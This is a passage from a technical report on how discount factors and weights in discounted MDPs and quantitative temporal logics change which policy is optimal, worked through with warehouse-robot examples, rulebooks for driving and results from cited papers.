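A discount factor such as 0.9725, at which the set of optimal policies changes, is a *breakpoint*. *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Feinberg and He, 2026) restates a well-known lemma that, in an MDP with finitely many states and actions and fixed rewards, finitely many breakpoints divide the range [0, 1) of discount factors into intervals. Within each interval the set of optimal policies stays the same. The optimal value is continuous over the whole range,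 even at breakpoints, because the policies that are optimal on either side of a breakpoint are also optimal at the breakpoint itself.

The lemma applies to both routes because the expected value of F_λ depot equals the discounted value of a single reward of 1, received at the first arrival.

Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, outline why the number of breakpoints is finite. If the agent follows one fixed policy, the values v of the states satisfy the linear equations v = r + γPv, where r lists the expected rewards and P the transition probabilities. Solving these equations gives each state's value as a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so it is either zero for every γ or zero at only finitely many. An MDP of this kind has finitely many deterministic policies that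 depend only on the current state, and it is enough to compare those.

Feinberg and He also bound how fast the optimal value can change with the discount factor. Someone who has solved the problem for one factor can therefore estimate the optimal value at another without solving it again. This is useful for tasks such as planning a budget, but the estimate doesn't show whether the robot's best route changes between the two factors.

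A specifier is unlikely to choose a discount exactly at a breakpoint. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves that if the rewards come from a continuous probability distribution, the chance of a breakpoint at any particular γ is zero. So a small enough change in the discount will nearly always leave the best behaviour unchanged. How small depends on the distance to the nearest breakpoint, which the specifier usually doesn't know.

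All of this assumes that the rewards stay the same while the discount changes. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), which became a chapter of Turner's thesis, proves that a designer can undo a change of discount by changing the rewards. For any old and new discount factors strictly between 0 and 1, some new reward function gives the same optimal policies and values at the new factor as the old reward function gave at the old factor. Like Pitis's theorem about adjusting the rewards, this result does not help the author of a formula such as F_λ depot.

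### How often two policies can change places

The polynomials also limit how often two policies can overtake each other. With |S| states, each value is a polynomial of degree at most |S| − 1 divided by one of degree at most |S|. Setting two such ratios equal and multiplying out gives a polynomial of degree at most 2|S| − 1, which has at most 2|S| − 1 roots. Turner applies this bound to each pair of policies and sums over pairs and starting states to bound the total number of changes. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that γ = 1 is always a root, which leaves at most 2|S| − 2 below 1. Turner conjectures that the true maximum is |S| − 1.

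Grand-Clément and Petrik also construct an example that comes close to the conjectured maximum. One action gives a reward of 1 immediately and ends the task. The other leads through a chain of states with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …, so its value is the polynomial r₀ + r₁γ + r₂γ² + … They can choose the rewards so that this polynomial crosses 1 wherever they like. With six states, for instance, the best action changes at γ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

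In a smaller example of theirs, an agent chooses between an immediate reward of 1 and an action whose rewards are 0, then 6, then −8. The action's value is 6γ − 8γ², which exceeds 1 only for γ between ¼ and ½. A very short-sighted agent gives little weight to the 6 and takes the 1. A moderately patient agent chooses the action because it gives more weight to the 6 and still too little to the loss that follows. A patient agent gives enough weight to both that it takes the 1, as the most impatient agent does.

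Negative rewards make this easy to arrange, but it can also happen with a plain discounted "eventually". Suppose the robot can reach the depot by lift or by ramp. The lift is available 30 per cent of the time and gets the robot there in 1 step. Otherwise, the robot has to wait and arrives at step 20. The ramp takes 4 steps, but the robot gets stuck 10 per cent of the time. The lift scores 0.3λ + 0.7λ^20 and the ramp scores 0.9λ^4.

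| λ | Lift | Ramp |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.180 | 0.117 |
| 0.9 | 0.355 | 0.590 |
| 0.995 | 0.932 | 0.882 |

The best route changes at λ ≈ 0.694 and again at λ ≈ 0.989. Below the first value, the robot is impatient and takes the lift for the 30 per cent chance of an immediate delivery. Above the second, it is very patient and takes the lift because the lift never fails. So a specifier who finds the same route at λ = 0.6 and λ = 0.995 cannot conclude that the route is the same in between.

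### Which environments allow a change at all

For deterministic environments, Turner works out exactly when changing γ can change the best behaviour. Suppose the robot can step from its current state to place A or place B, and B leads in one step to a place C that A does not lead to directly. Some reward function makes the best action depend on γ if and only if the environment contains such places and either the robot cannot step directly from its current state to C, or A has neither a step back to itself nor a step to B.

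In the simplest case, a locker worth 0.1 is next to the robot and a depot worth 1 is behind a corridor. A robot with a very low discount factor γ goes to the locker, and a more patient one goes through the corridor to the depot. Turner shows that with these rewards the change comes at γ ≈ 0.115 at the latest, even if he makes the rest of the map as favourable to the locker as he can. If the robot could jump from any place to any other in a single step, the best behaviour would not depend on γ, because it would always pay to take the best available reward immediately.

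Nearly any realistic warehouse map meets the condition, since warehouses have corridors. But the theorem shows only that *some* reward function makes the best policy change with γ. Turner also lists reward functions that never do, including one that rewards a single state in a deterministic environment. The best policy is then the shortest path to that state for every γ, which agrees with the earlier observation that every λ ranks guaranteed deliveries by arrival time. When transitions are random, the best policy can depend on γ even if only one state is rewarded. Turner's counterexample has one fifty-fifty transition and a breakpoint at γ = ½. In the two-route example, too, λ matters because of the 0.8 probability.

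### Conflicting goals: waiting 7, 69 or 693 steps

So far λ has decided between a few routes. In some formulas it sets the behaviour directly. One is the earlier loading-bay formula, G_λ p ∧ F_λ ¬p, which asks the robot both to wait and to leave soon. The best number of steps k to wait is near the point where 1 − λ^k and λ^k are equal, which is at

k = log 0.5 / log λ.

| λ | Best number of steps to wait | Score |
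|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 0.478 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.4998 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 0.4999 |

At one step per second, the robot waits seven seconds, a little over a minute or eleven and a half minutes, depending on λ. The three scores are almost the same, so the difference can't be seen from the score. The robot waits for about one half-life in each case, so whoever chooses λ also chooses the waiting time, intentionally or not. Alur and colleagues describe the same pattern for F_λ p ∧ G_λ q with unrelated p and q, where the optimal policy is to try to keep q true for log 0.5 / log λ steps and then reach p as fast as possible.

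A robot that waits 69 steps, the best choice for a discount factor of 0.99, scores only about 0.067 if the factor is 0.999.

The lemma about finitely many breakpoints does not apply to this formula. Each additional step of waiting has its own interval of λ where it is optimal. Waiting seven steps is best for λ from about 0.899 to 0.912, eight from there to about 0.922, and so on. There are 624 breakpoints between 0.99 and 0.999, and infinitely many between 0.999 and 1.

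This is because the lemma holds the MDP and its rewards fixed, whereas the reward machine that Alur and colleagues build from a formula changes with λ. To score an "or", which takes the larger of two values, their machine runs the machines for both halves in parallel and records which half has the higher value so far and by how much. It divides this lead after n steps by λ^n, the most that either half can still gain. When the ratio reaches 1, the lower half can no longer overtake the other, so the machine stops tracking it. (An "and" works the same way with the signs reversed.) In the loading-bay formula, the lead after n steps of waiting is 1 − λ^n, so the ratio reaches 1 when λ^n falls to ½, which again takes 7, 69 or 693 steps. A discount factor closer to 1 therefore requires a larger machine and a policy with more memory.

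### Several discount factors

In the earlier example with two discount factors, the robot needs infinite memory because its best stay k₁ in the second state depends on its chance wait k₀ in the first. The best stay lies near the solution of

λ₂^k₁ · (1 + (λ₂/λ₁)^k₀) = 1.

If the factors are equal, the fraction is 1 and k₀ drops out, leaving log 0.5 / log λ, as at the loading bay. If λ₁ = 0.8 and λ₂ = 0.9, the fraction is 1.125, and its power grows without limit as k₀ increases. During the chance wait, one goal loses 20 per cent of its value at every step and the other loses 10 per cent, so after twenty steps their relative worth has changed by a factor of more than ten. Since the score is the smaller of the two values, the robot has to stay longer to make up for the goal that has lost more. For long waits, each further step of waiting adds about 1.1 steps to the best stay.

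The need for infinite memory matters less in practice, because Alur and colleagues show that for any margin ε, a policy with finite memory comes within ε of the best score. In this example the score can't exceed 0.8^k₀, which is about 0.012 after a wait of twenty steps, so a robot that stops counting at twenty loses very little. The sensitivity to the discount factors is a bigger worry. After a wait of ten steps, raising λ₂ from 0.9 to 0.95 moves the balance point from 13.7 steps to 36.7. When Alur and colleagues wrote, it was also an open problem whether any algorithm can compute optimal policies for discounted LTL in general, even given all the probabilities.

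### Does behaviour settle near 1?

The usual way to address worries about the discount is to choose a factor close to 1, where the best behaviour stops changing. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has a *Blackwell-optimal* policy, which is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1. Such a policy also achieves the highest long-run average reward, and it is an attractive goal when a problem has no natural discount factor.

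To use this, a specifier has to know how close to 1 the discount factor must be. Grand-Clément and Petrik define the *Blackwell discount factor* γ_bw as the smallest number such that, for every γ between it and 1, the optimal policies are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones. γ_bw is 0.9725 for the two routes and about 0.989 for the lift and the ramp.

Grand-Clément and Petrik warn against confusing γ_bw with the point from which one particular Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal, a difference they say the literature often overlooks. Their example is the earlier choice between an immediate 1 and the action worth 6γ − 8γ², with a third action added whose value is (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². The immediate 1 is always optimal from γ = ½ upwards. But the third action's value rises to 1 at γ = ¾, so a program that solves the problem at ¾ may return that action, which is not Blackwell-optimal. γ_bw is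 therefore ¾, not ½.

They also prove the first upper bound on γ_bw that needs no assumptions about the structure of the MDP. Suppose all probabilities and rewards are fractions with a common denominator m, and the numerators of the rewards are at most r∞ in size. Then γ_bw < 1 − η, where

η = 1 / (2 · N^(N/2+2) · (L + 1)^N), with N = 2|S| − 1 and L = 2 · |S| · r∞ · m^(2|S|) · 4^|S|.

The proof uses the polynomials again. Both γ = 1 and the last breakpoint are roots of a polynomial of known degree whose coefficients, after scaling, are whole numbers of limited size. Rump proved that two different roots of such a polynomial cannot be too close together.

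The bound is extremely conservative. For the two-route problem, modelled with 13 states and a common denominator of 5, η is about 4 × 10^−724, although the true γ_bw is 0.9725. Ordinary computer arithmetic, with about sixteen digits, rounds 1 − η to 1, so the bound does not give a specifier a usable λ. It still has theoretical value, because the number of digits in η grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and linear programming can therefore find a Blackwell-optimal policy in polynomial time. Grand-Clément and Petrik expect that others can tighten the bound.

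No single value of λ can be safe for every problem either, because their chain of rewards can put the last breakpoint anywhere below 1. Realistic problems can also require a λ very close to 1. If a detour of a thousand steps removes a 1 per cent risk, the robot takes it only for λ above about 0.99999.

Even a specifier who gets above γ_bw may not get the specification she wanted. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, study tasks with a time limit in which the agent either reaches its goal or fails. They prove that a Blackwell-optimal policy maximises the probability of success and, among the policies that do so, minimises the average number of steps to success. Their argument starts from the approximation that, for λ = 1 − ε, a policy with success probability p and an average of L steps when it succeeds scores about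 p·(1 − ε·L). For the two routes this gives 0.8·(1 − 2ε) and 1 − 10ε, which are equal at ε ≈ 0.024, close to the true breakpoint. As ε approaches zero, the policy with the higher p scores higher, and L affects the ranking only when policies have equal p.

The warehouse manager can specify reliability first and speed second without using λ. But if she would give up some reliability for speed, λ has to be below γ_bw, where the best policy depends on its value. Moving λ close to 1 therefore removes the sensitivity by removing the trade-off that the discount was meant to express.

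For the loading-bay formula, no fixed waiting time is optimal for all λ close to 1, so the best waiting time keeps changing as λ approaches 1. Any fixed waiting time k scores at most 1 − λ^k, which goes to 0 as λ approaches 1, while the best score stays near ½. This seems to happen because the two goals conflict, since without discounting the formula is a contradiction. The earlier formula about the shortcut and the detour has no such conflict, because the detour meets both goals. It has a single breakpoint, at about 0.869, and the detour is best for every λ above it.

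### Theorems that a suitable γ exists

Another approach is to keep the specification in plain LTL, without any discount, and use γ only for learning. Several papers prove that this is possible for a suitable γ. Shao's doctoral thesis, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2025), has one of the more explicit versions. Like the method of Bozkurt and colleagues, it rewards the learner for visits to an automaton's accepting states. Each reward is at most U. The discount is 1 − r after a reward r, and γ after any other step. Shao proves that for every finite MDP, there are values of U and γ for which the policy with the highest expected return is also the most likely to satisfy the formula.

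The proof sketch shows where these values come from. Every run of a finite MDP under a fixed policy eventually enters a region that it never leaves. If that region contains no accepting state, the run fails. Shao uses three averages:

- C∅ is the number of accepting states that the agent visits before it enters a failing region.
- C_F is the number of non-accepting states that it visits before it enters a successful region.
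- N is the number of steps between accepting visits once it is there.

Choosing U = 1/C∅ and γ = 1 − 1/(C∅·N + C_F) is then enough. This U keeps a run that is bound to fail from collecting too much reward along the way, and this γ keeps a successful run from losing too much reward to delay.

All three averages depend on the transition probabilities, which a learner doesn't know at the start. Shao suggests using upper bounds instead: |S|/p_min for C∅ and C_F, and |S| for N, where p_min is the smallest transition probability above zero. Using these bounds still requires knowing something important about the probabilities, namely p_min. In one of his test environments, a frozen lake with 64 squares, the agent moves in the intended direction or slips to either side, each with probability ⅓. The bounds give C∅ and C_F of at most 192, so γ would be about 0.99992 and U about 0.005. Shao used γ =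 0.99 and U = 0.1 in his experiments, and his method, with an additional technique for reusing experience, still reached the optimal policy. The general bounds can therefore be much stricter than necessary, but to choose values without them he had to rely on a judgement about the environment.

The theorem says that every environment has a suitable γ, but a specifier who does not know the environment needs one γ that suits them all. The two routes show why no such γ exists. Under plain LTL the sure route is better whenever the risk δ is above zero, but for any fixed γ below 1, a small enough δ makes the discounted learner choose the risky route. Alur and colleagues make a similar point about earlier translations from LTL to discounted rewards, which rely on parameters that depend on the unknown transition probabilities.

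How much probability of success the learner loses depends on the task. When the detour adds d steps, the learner takes the risky route only if δ is below 1 − γ^d. For d = 8 and γ = 0.999, it therefore gives up at most 0.8 percentage points of success, which may be acceptable. For a task that the robot has to perform safely forever, the loss can be total, as in the earlier example with one safe state and two actions.

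### Experiments that vary the discount

Shao tested the effect of γ on a grid in which the robot must eventually stay on squares marked "a" and never enter one marked "c". Some accepting squares are easy to reach but lead to a dead end, and the robot can succeed only by going through a gate that lets it pass at random. Shao ran each setting 100 times and used a model checker to compute the exact success probability of the learned policies. The learner found the optimal policy with γ = 0.99 and 0.995, but not with γ = 0.9. These results fit his formula, which gives 0.95 as sufficient with C∅ and C_F of at most 10 and N = 1, but they don't show where between 0.9 and 0.99 the behaviour changes. The learner also missed the optimal policy when U was 0.5 instead of 0.1.

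Ayoub and colleagues varied the discount for language models that solve mathematics problems. A model writes out its reasoning and then an answer, and a checker gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Ayoub and colleagues multiplied this reward by γ^K, where K is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the reasoning. In this report's terms, this is a discounted "eventually correct". They discounted only the reasoning, because when they discounted the whole response, the models sometimes left out required formatting or dropped zeros from long numbers.

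On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, discounting shortened Qwen2.5 7B's average response from 218 to 170 tokens, and accuracy stayed at 91.1 per cent. On the harder MATH set, the average fell from 491 to 385 tokens and accuracy from 64.8 to 64.6 per cent. On a set of olympiad problems, the average response of Phi-4, a larger model, fell from 1,060 to 708 tokens and accuracy from 36.9 to 35.7 per cent. However, Ayoub and colleagues chose γ after seeing the training results, reporting the run with the shortest responses among the discounted runs that matched the undiscounted run's training accuracy. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a suitable γ exists for these models, but weaker evidence that anyone could have chosen it beforehand.

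They also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, with a range of discount factors. Lower factors reliably shortened the responses, and discounting too strongly also reduced accuracy. Each problem has its own breakpoint, and averaging over many problems blurs them, so one would not expect a single sharp breakpoint in the results.

Ayoub and colleagues suggest choosing γ by a bisection search, which moves it away from 1 until accuracy begins to drop. The search requires repeated training runs but no knowledge of the environment, and it works because the definition of accuracy does not depend on γ. A warehouse manager could use it if her aim is to deliver every parcel that can be delivered and then to save time. If she wants to trade some deliveries for speed, she cannot choose γ from the delivery rate alone, and must also decide how many lost parcels she would accept for a faster service.

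## Do quality weights mean anything beyond the order they impose?

Almagor and colleagues give a weight of ¾ to a grant in the same turn and ¼ to a grant one turn later in their request-and-grant formula. Two years later, Almagor and Kupferman used the same formula with ⅔ and ⅓. Both pairs of weights rank a grant in both turns first, a grant only in the same turn second, and a grant only in the next turn third. If the weights express only this order, either pair will do for a specifier who agrees with it, but if they express more, the two formulas may call for different systems.

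### Scale types and admissible relabellings

Measurement theory, which studies what numbers record about the things they describe, offers a test. A surveyor can write down a length in metres or in feet without changing any fact about it, so no conclusion about lengths should depend on the unit. A change of numbers that preserves everything the measurement recorded is an *admissible relabelling*, and the admissible relabellings define the type of the scale. Marichal and Mesiar (2009), in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, distinguish these types:

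| Scale | Admissible relabellings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio | x → r·x, with r > 0 | length, duration |
| Interval | x → r·x + s, with r > 0 | temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit |
| Ordinal | every strictly increasing function | ratings from "bad" to "excellent" |

A statement is *meaningful* if no admissible relabelling changes whether it is true. "This parcel is twice as heavy as that one" is meaningful, but "today is twice as warm as yesterday" is not, because 20 and 10 degrees Celsius are 68 and 50 degrees Fahrenheit.

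Averaging ordinal ratings can change which option looks better when the ratings are relabelled, even if their order stays the same. In Marichal and Mesiar's example, one pair of ratings is 3 and 5 and another is 1 and 8. The averages are 4 and 4.5, so the second pair looks better. If the ratings record only an order, someone else could use 4 instead of 3 and 7 instead of 5, and keep 1 and 8. The averages would then be 5.5 and 4.5, so the first pair would look better.

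### Which operators survive

Suppose a specifier uses satisfaction values only to express an order. She can then relabel them with any continuous, strictly increasing function φ that satisfies φ(0) = 0 and φ(1) = 1, and this should not change how a formula ranks traces.

"And" passes because relabelling two values does not change which is smaller, so min(φ(x), φ(y)) = φ(min(x, y)). "Or", F and G pass for the same reason.

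A relabelling φ commutes with negation only if φ(1 − x) = 1 − φ(x), meaning that it treats the scale symmetrically around ½. Squaring is not symmetric, so it can reverse the order of two values when one is negated. If p has value 0.6 and q has value 0.5, "not p" is worth 0.4, less than q. After squaring, p is worth 0.36 and q 0.25, so "not p" is worth 0.64, more than q. This doesn't affect the request-and-grant formula, which negates only the request, whose value is always 0 or 1.

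Weighted averages do not survive every order-preserving relabelling, even when the same one is applied to all values. Marichal and Mesiar report that, apart from the constants 0 and 1, the only continuous functions that do are those built from minimums and maximums.

Multiplication by a constant is not on that list either, though it may be harmless in a particular formula. In F(depot ∨ 0.6·locker) the only possible scores are 0, 0.6 and 1, so the 0.6 only marks the middle rank. If the F is discounted, the size of the weight also matters. With λ = 0.9, using the locker now (0.6) beats reaching the depot in five steps (0.590) but not in four (0.656). Squaring every score changes λ to 0.81 and the locker's weight to 0.36, but the robot still makes the same choices. Together, the weight and the discount factor determine how long it is worth waiting to reach the depot instead of using the locker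 now. Here that is log 0.6 / log 0.9 ≈ 4.85 steps, a number a warehouse manager could have given directly.

### Two weights, two policies

Whether the change from ¾ to ⅔ matters depends on what happens to the scores afterwards. Write w for the weight of the immediate grant, and suppose an engineer has two policies for the server. The steady policy grants every request at once for a single turn, so every run scores w. The ambitious policy gives full service on 60 per cent of runs and only late grants on the rest, so it scores 1 on the first kind of run and 1 − w on the second. Its expected score is

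0.6 + 0.4·(1 − w) = 1 − 0.4w.

The two policies have equal value when w = 1 − 0.4w, which gives w = 5/7 ≈ 0.714. This lies between the two published weights.

| w | Steady policy | Ambitious policy |
|---|---|---|
| ¾ | 0.750 | 0.700 |
| ⅔ | 0.667 | 0.733 |

The engineer should choose the steady policy if the weight is ¾ and the ambitious one if it is ⅔, even though both weights rank single runs identically. If the ambitious policy gives full service with probability q, it is the better choice when q exceeds 2 − 1/w, where w is the weight. That threshold is ⅔ for a weight of ¾ and ½ for a weight of ⅔.

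If the engineer rates each policy by its worst run, as in the 2014 paper, the steady policy scores w and the ambitious one 1 − w, so the steady policy wins for every w above ½. The exact weight starts to matter in the 2016 paper, where the algorithm maximises an expectation.

That paper also has an example in which the scores are easier to justify. An electric car's battery can be replaced only at charging stations, which turn up at random over a run of k steps. Replacing the battery at step t scores t/k, because an early replacement is wasteful, and missing every station scores 0. Let k = 3, let each step be a station with probability 0.6, and suppose the car is at a station at step 2. Replacing the battery now scores ⅔ and waiting has an expected score of 0.6, so the car should replace it. If the score were (t/k)², which ranks the outcomes in the same order, replacing it now would score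 4/9 and the car should wait.

t/k is preferable here because, if batteries wear evenly, it is the share of the battery's life that the car has used, which an engineer can measure. The score of 0 for missing every station has no such support, since it makes stranding the car no worse than throwing away a new battery.

### Scores as utilities

A score whose expectation an algorithm maximises acts as a *cardinal utility*, which means that the sizes of the gaps between scores count as well as their order. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a person's preferences justify such numbers. Her preferences must cover *lotteries*, in which each outcome has a known probability, and must meet four conditions:

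- She can compare any two lotteries.
- If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- If B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. (This is *continuity*.)
- If she prefers A to B, she also prefers a mixture of A with any third lottery to the same mixture of B with it. (This is *independence*.)

Some utility function ranks all lotteries by expected value in the same order she does if and only if these conditions hold. Pitis bases his argument about discount factors on the same standard axioms. The utilities form an interval scale, so averages of them are meaningful. Once no grant is set to 0 and a full grant to 1, her preferences determine every other utility, so assigning any value in between is a claim about those preferences.

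Under this reading, w = ¾ means that a certain short grant is exactly as good to her as a 75 per cent chance of a full grant and a 25 per cent chance of none. People may not be able to answer such questions reliably, but the questions have a definite meaning. The formula also gives a late grant 1 − w, so the two probabilities have to add up to 1. Someone who equates a short grant with a 75 per cent chance of a full one, and a late grant with a 40 per cent chance, cannot express this with any w. She needs a different quality operator, and LTL[F] allows any function that turns the two values into a score.

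Even a well-chosen w does not make the score of a whole run a utility. Because of the G in front, a run with a hundred late grants scores the same as a run with one. An algorithm that maximises the expected score therefore ranks the two runs equally, but few people who run servers would consider them equally good. The condition applies to the score of the complete formula, so the specifier has to compare lotteries over whole runs as well as over single requests.

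### What soundness settles in weighted STL

Mehdipour and colleagues state a *soundness theorem* for weighted signal temporal logic. Whatever positive weights the specifier chooses, a signal satisfies the formula if its weighted robustness is positive and violates it if its weighted robustness is negative. A score of 0 leaves the question open. Their proof sketch starts with the basic statements, which carry no weights and so have the right sign. The score of an "and" or an "always" must have the same sign as its smallest part, and the score of an "or" or an "eventually" must have the same sign as its largest, so the sign stays right at every step up to the whole formula.

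*A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2024) proves the same for the simpler version, which only multiplies scores by weights, since multiplying by a positive number never changes a score's sign. Its motivating example is a stop sign that some drivers prefer to roll through slowly. If the formula requires a full stop, no weights can rank a rolling stop above a full one.

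Soundness does not determine how to rank two signals that both satisfy the formula. Suppose two requirements have weights of 4 and 2. One signal meets them with margins of 2 and 1, and another meets them with margins of 1 and 2. Mehdipour and colleagues normalise the weights to ⅔ and ⅓, then multiply the margin of each satisfied requirement by 1 minus its normalised weight.

| Version | Margins 2 and 1 | Margins 1 and 2 |
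|---|---|---|
| Mehdipour and colleagues | min(⅔, ⅔) ≈ 0.67 | min(⅓, 4/3) ≈ 0.33 |
| Karagulle and colleagues | min(8, 2) = 2 | min(4, 4) = 4 |

Both versions are sound, but with the same weights they rank the two signals in opposite orders. A phrase such as "twice as important" therefore has no fixed meaning for signals that satisfy the specification until someone chooses a version.

Soundness also does not help when every available signal violates the formula. Mehdipour and colleagues describe a car that must reach a goal within seven steps, stay in its lane and avoid a blocked area, on a road where it cannot do all three. One path crosses the blocked area and the other leaves the lane, each for two of eight time points. In the version of robustness that averages violations over time, each path scores −¼ times the normalised weight of the rule it breaks, so the car changes lanes if the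 rule about the blocked area has the heavier weight.

But that weight also sets a rate of exchange between the two requirements. If avoiding the blocked area weighs twice as much as lane keeping, and the lane change takes five time points while the crossing still takes two, the car drives through the blocked area. The weight therefore doesn't express the rule that the car must never cross the blocked area if there is any way round it.

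### Metres, seconds and hidden weights

Robustness can contain weights even when the formula has none, because a minimum or maximum compares clearance in metres with spare time in seconds as bare numbers. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) notes that the result has no direct physical interpretation, and that the problem comes from the standard robustness of STL.

Suppose the narrow route takes the robot within 0.5 metres of the shelves and gets it to the depot 20 seconds before the deadline. The wide route keeps it 2 metres away and gets it there 6 seconds early. The score is the smaller of the two margins, so the narrow route scores 0.5, the wide route scores 2, and the robot takes the wide route. If an engineer switches the distances to centimetres, the margins become 50 and 20 for the narrow route and 200 and 6 for the wide one, so the scores are 20 and 6 and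 the robot takes the narrow route.

A common remedy, and the one that *Quantitative Monitoring* suggests, is to divide each quantity by its operating bounds:

| Bounds | Narrow route | Wide route |
|---|---|---|
| 5 metres, 30 seconds | min(0.10, 0.67) = 0.10 | min(0.40, 0.20) = 0.20 |
| 5 metres, 90 seconds | min(0.10, 0.22) = 0.10 | min(0.40, 0.07) = 0.07 |

The units no longer matter, but the bounds do. Dividing by 5 metres and 30 seconds is the same as using weights of 1/5 and 1/30, so a metre of clearance counts as much as 6 seconds. If the time bound is 90 seconds, a metre counts as much as 18 seconds. The bounds describe what the warehouse and its sensors allow, which doesn't justify trading metres for seconds at that rate. Someone who allows longer deadlines and updates the bound may send the robot closer to the shelves without changing any weight.

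The scaling can also vary between signals. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) scales robustness by an "effective range" that depends on the formula, the signal and the time. The paper notes that, relative to its range, one signal can be closer than another to violating the formula even though it is further away in absolute terms.

In *falsification*, an algorithm looks for a violation by pushing robustness down. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification* (2019) calls the effect of mixed scales the "scale problem" and says that the choice of units can affect how efficiently the search works. Because of soundness, a negative score is a real violation in any units, so a bad scale mainly wastes search time or makes the search miss a violation. A bad scale is a more serious problem for a planner that maximises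 robustness, because the scale determines where the robot goes.

Keeping only the order of each quantity does not help either. If clearance and punctuality each have their own ordinal scale, a specifier may relabel one without relabelling the other. Marichal and Mesiar show that, on scales without end points, any single score that remains meaningful under all such relabellings depends on just one of its inputs, which rules out even the minimum. In the first section's example, changing λ from 0.9 to 0.8 reversed the ranking of the shortcut and the detour, although the order of arrival times and the order of violation times stayed the same.

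Lengths and durations are ratio scales, though, so weights on them can mean more. Marichal and Mesiar cite a result that continuous scores which respect independent changes of unit are products of powers, such as metres^a · seconds^b. The time-averaging version of robustness by Mehdipour and colleagues has this form when a signal satisfies every part of a conjunction, because it takes a weighted geometric mean. With equal weights, the narrow route scores √(0.5·20) ≈ 3.16 and the wide route √(2·6) ≈ 3.46, and the wide route stays ahead in centimetres or minutes. The exponents are still a choice, and giving time twice the weight of clearance puts the narrow route ahead, but their meaning does not depend on units. Equal exponents mean that doubling the clearance makes up for halving the spare time. If the robot violates both requirements, this version adds up the weighted shortfalls, so the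 units matter again.

### Priorities instead of weights

Marichal and Mesiar's result about ordinal scales concerns single scores, but a ranking of traces does not have to come from a single score. Another way to rank two traces is to compare them on the most important rule first and look at the next rule only if they tie. This *lexicographic* order never requires comparing metres with seconds, so relabelling each rule's scale separately does not change the ranking.

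In some specifications, people seem to mean only the order. *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (Camacho, Bienvenu and McIlraith, 2018) describes a home robot that should do the laundry, wash the dishes and cook dinner before its battery dies, where dinner matters most and the dishes come second. The paper uses this example to motivate numerical quality measures, but the example gives only an order. Weights of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15 for dinner, dishes and laundry fit that order, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, but only the first set makes dinner alone better than the other two chores together. A specifier who wants dinner to take priority over any combination of the other chores can use a lexicographic order without weights.

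Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, developed this idea for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. A *rule* assigns each possible outcome a violation score of 0 or more, and a *rulebook* ranks the rules by priority. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. The scores keep their own units and don't have to be converted to a common one. In an example from *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a car that strays one metre into the next lane can have a lane-keeping violation score of 1 metre.

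A rulebook may leave some rules unranked. In one of Censi and colleagues' examples, a car meets an obstacle and has four options:

- Path a leads up to the obstacle and stops there.
- Path b stays in the lane but passes too close to the obstacle.
- Path c leaves the lane and keeps its distance.
- Path d does the same as c but is longer.

Getting past the obstacle has the highest priority and a short path the lowest, with lane keeping and clearance in between. If nobody ranks lane keeping against clearance, the rulebook still puts b, c and d above a, and c above d, but it does not compare b with c or d. The best path is b if lane keeping ranks higher and c if clearance does. With weights, the specifier would have had to settle this question at the start, possibly without noticing.

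In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) tested such an order against an existing dataset in which people had judged pairs of trajectories in 92 scenarios. They collected 19 driving rules, sorted them into groups and ranked the groups, with safety-critical rules first. The ranking agreed with the human preference on 80.9 per cent of pairs, compared with 82.3 per cent for a random forest trained on such judgements and 79.1 per cent for a logistic regression. The typical annotator agrees with the aggregate only about 84 per cent of the time, so adding weights could not have improved the match much.

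This is good evidence that an order alone can work well, but the test left out the rules on progress and comfort because the dataset did not support them. Those rules rank lowest, which is where strict priority should do the most harm.

Chang and colleagues also searched for the best order in each scenario separately, which raised agreement to about 86 per cent. Because each order was chosen to fit the judgements it was scored on, this figure doesn't show how well such orders would predict new judgements. In one scenario, where several pedestrians walked close to the car, the default order made the car swerve to gain clearance, but most people preferred it to hold its course. Chang and colleagues attribute this to responsibility, since the pedestrians had caused the lack of clearance. People could also have been willing to give up a little clearance to avoid an abrupt manoeuvre, and the experiment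 does not separate the two explanations.

### What strict priority costs

Under a strict order, any gain on a higher rule outweighs any loss on a lower one. If the warehouse robot ranks maximising clearance above punctuality, it will delay its arrival by an hour to gain one more millimetre of clearance. Punctuality would matter only when two routes had the same clearance, which would hardly ever happen because measured distances are almost never exactly equal.

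Censi and colleagues' rules avoid this by giving a score of 0 to everything that is good enough. Their speed rule counts only the time above 45 km/h, and their clearance rule applies only below a minimum distance C₀, which someone sets by hand or learns from data. If the robot's clearance rule measures the shortfall below C₀ and C₀ is 0.5 metres, both routes comply and the narrow one wins because it is earlier. If C₀ is 0.6 metres, the narrow route falls short by 0.1 metres and the wide one wins, however late it is. The choice of C₀ therefore affects the trade-off between clearance and time, as a weight would, but below C₀ any gain in clearance still outweighs any delay.

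Weights can also be reintroduced explicitly. Censi and colleagues let a developer merge two rules of equal rank, such as clearance on the left and on the right, into a·r₁ + b·r₂ for any positive a and b.

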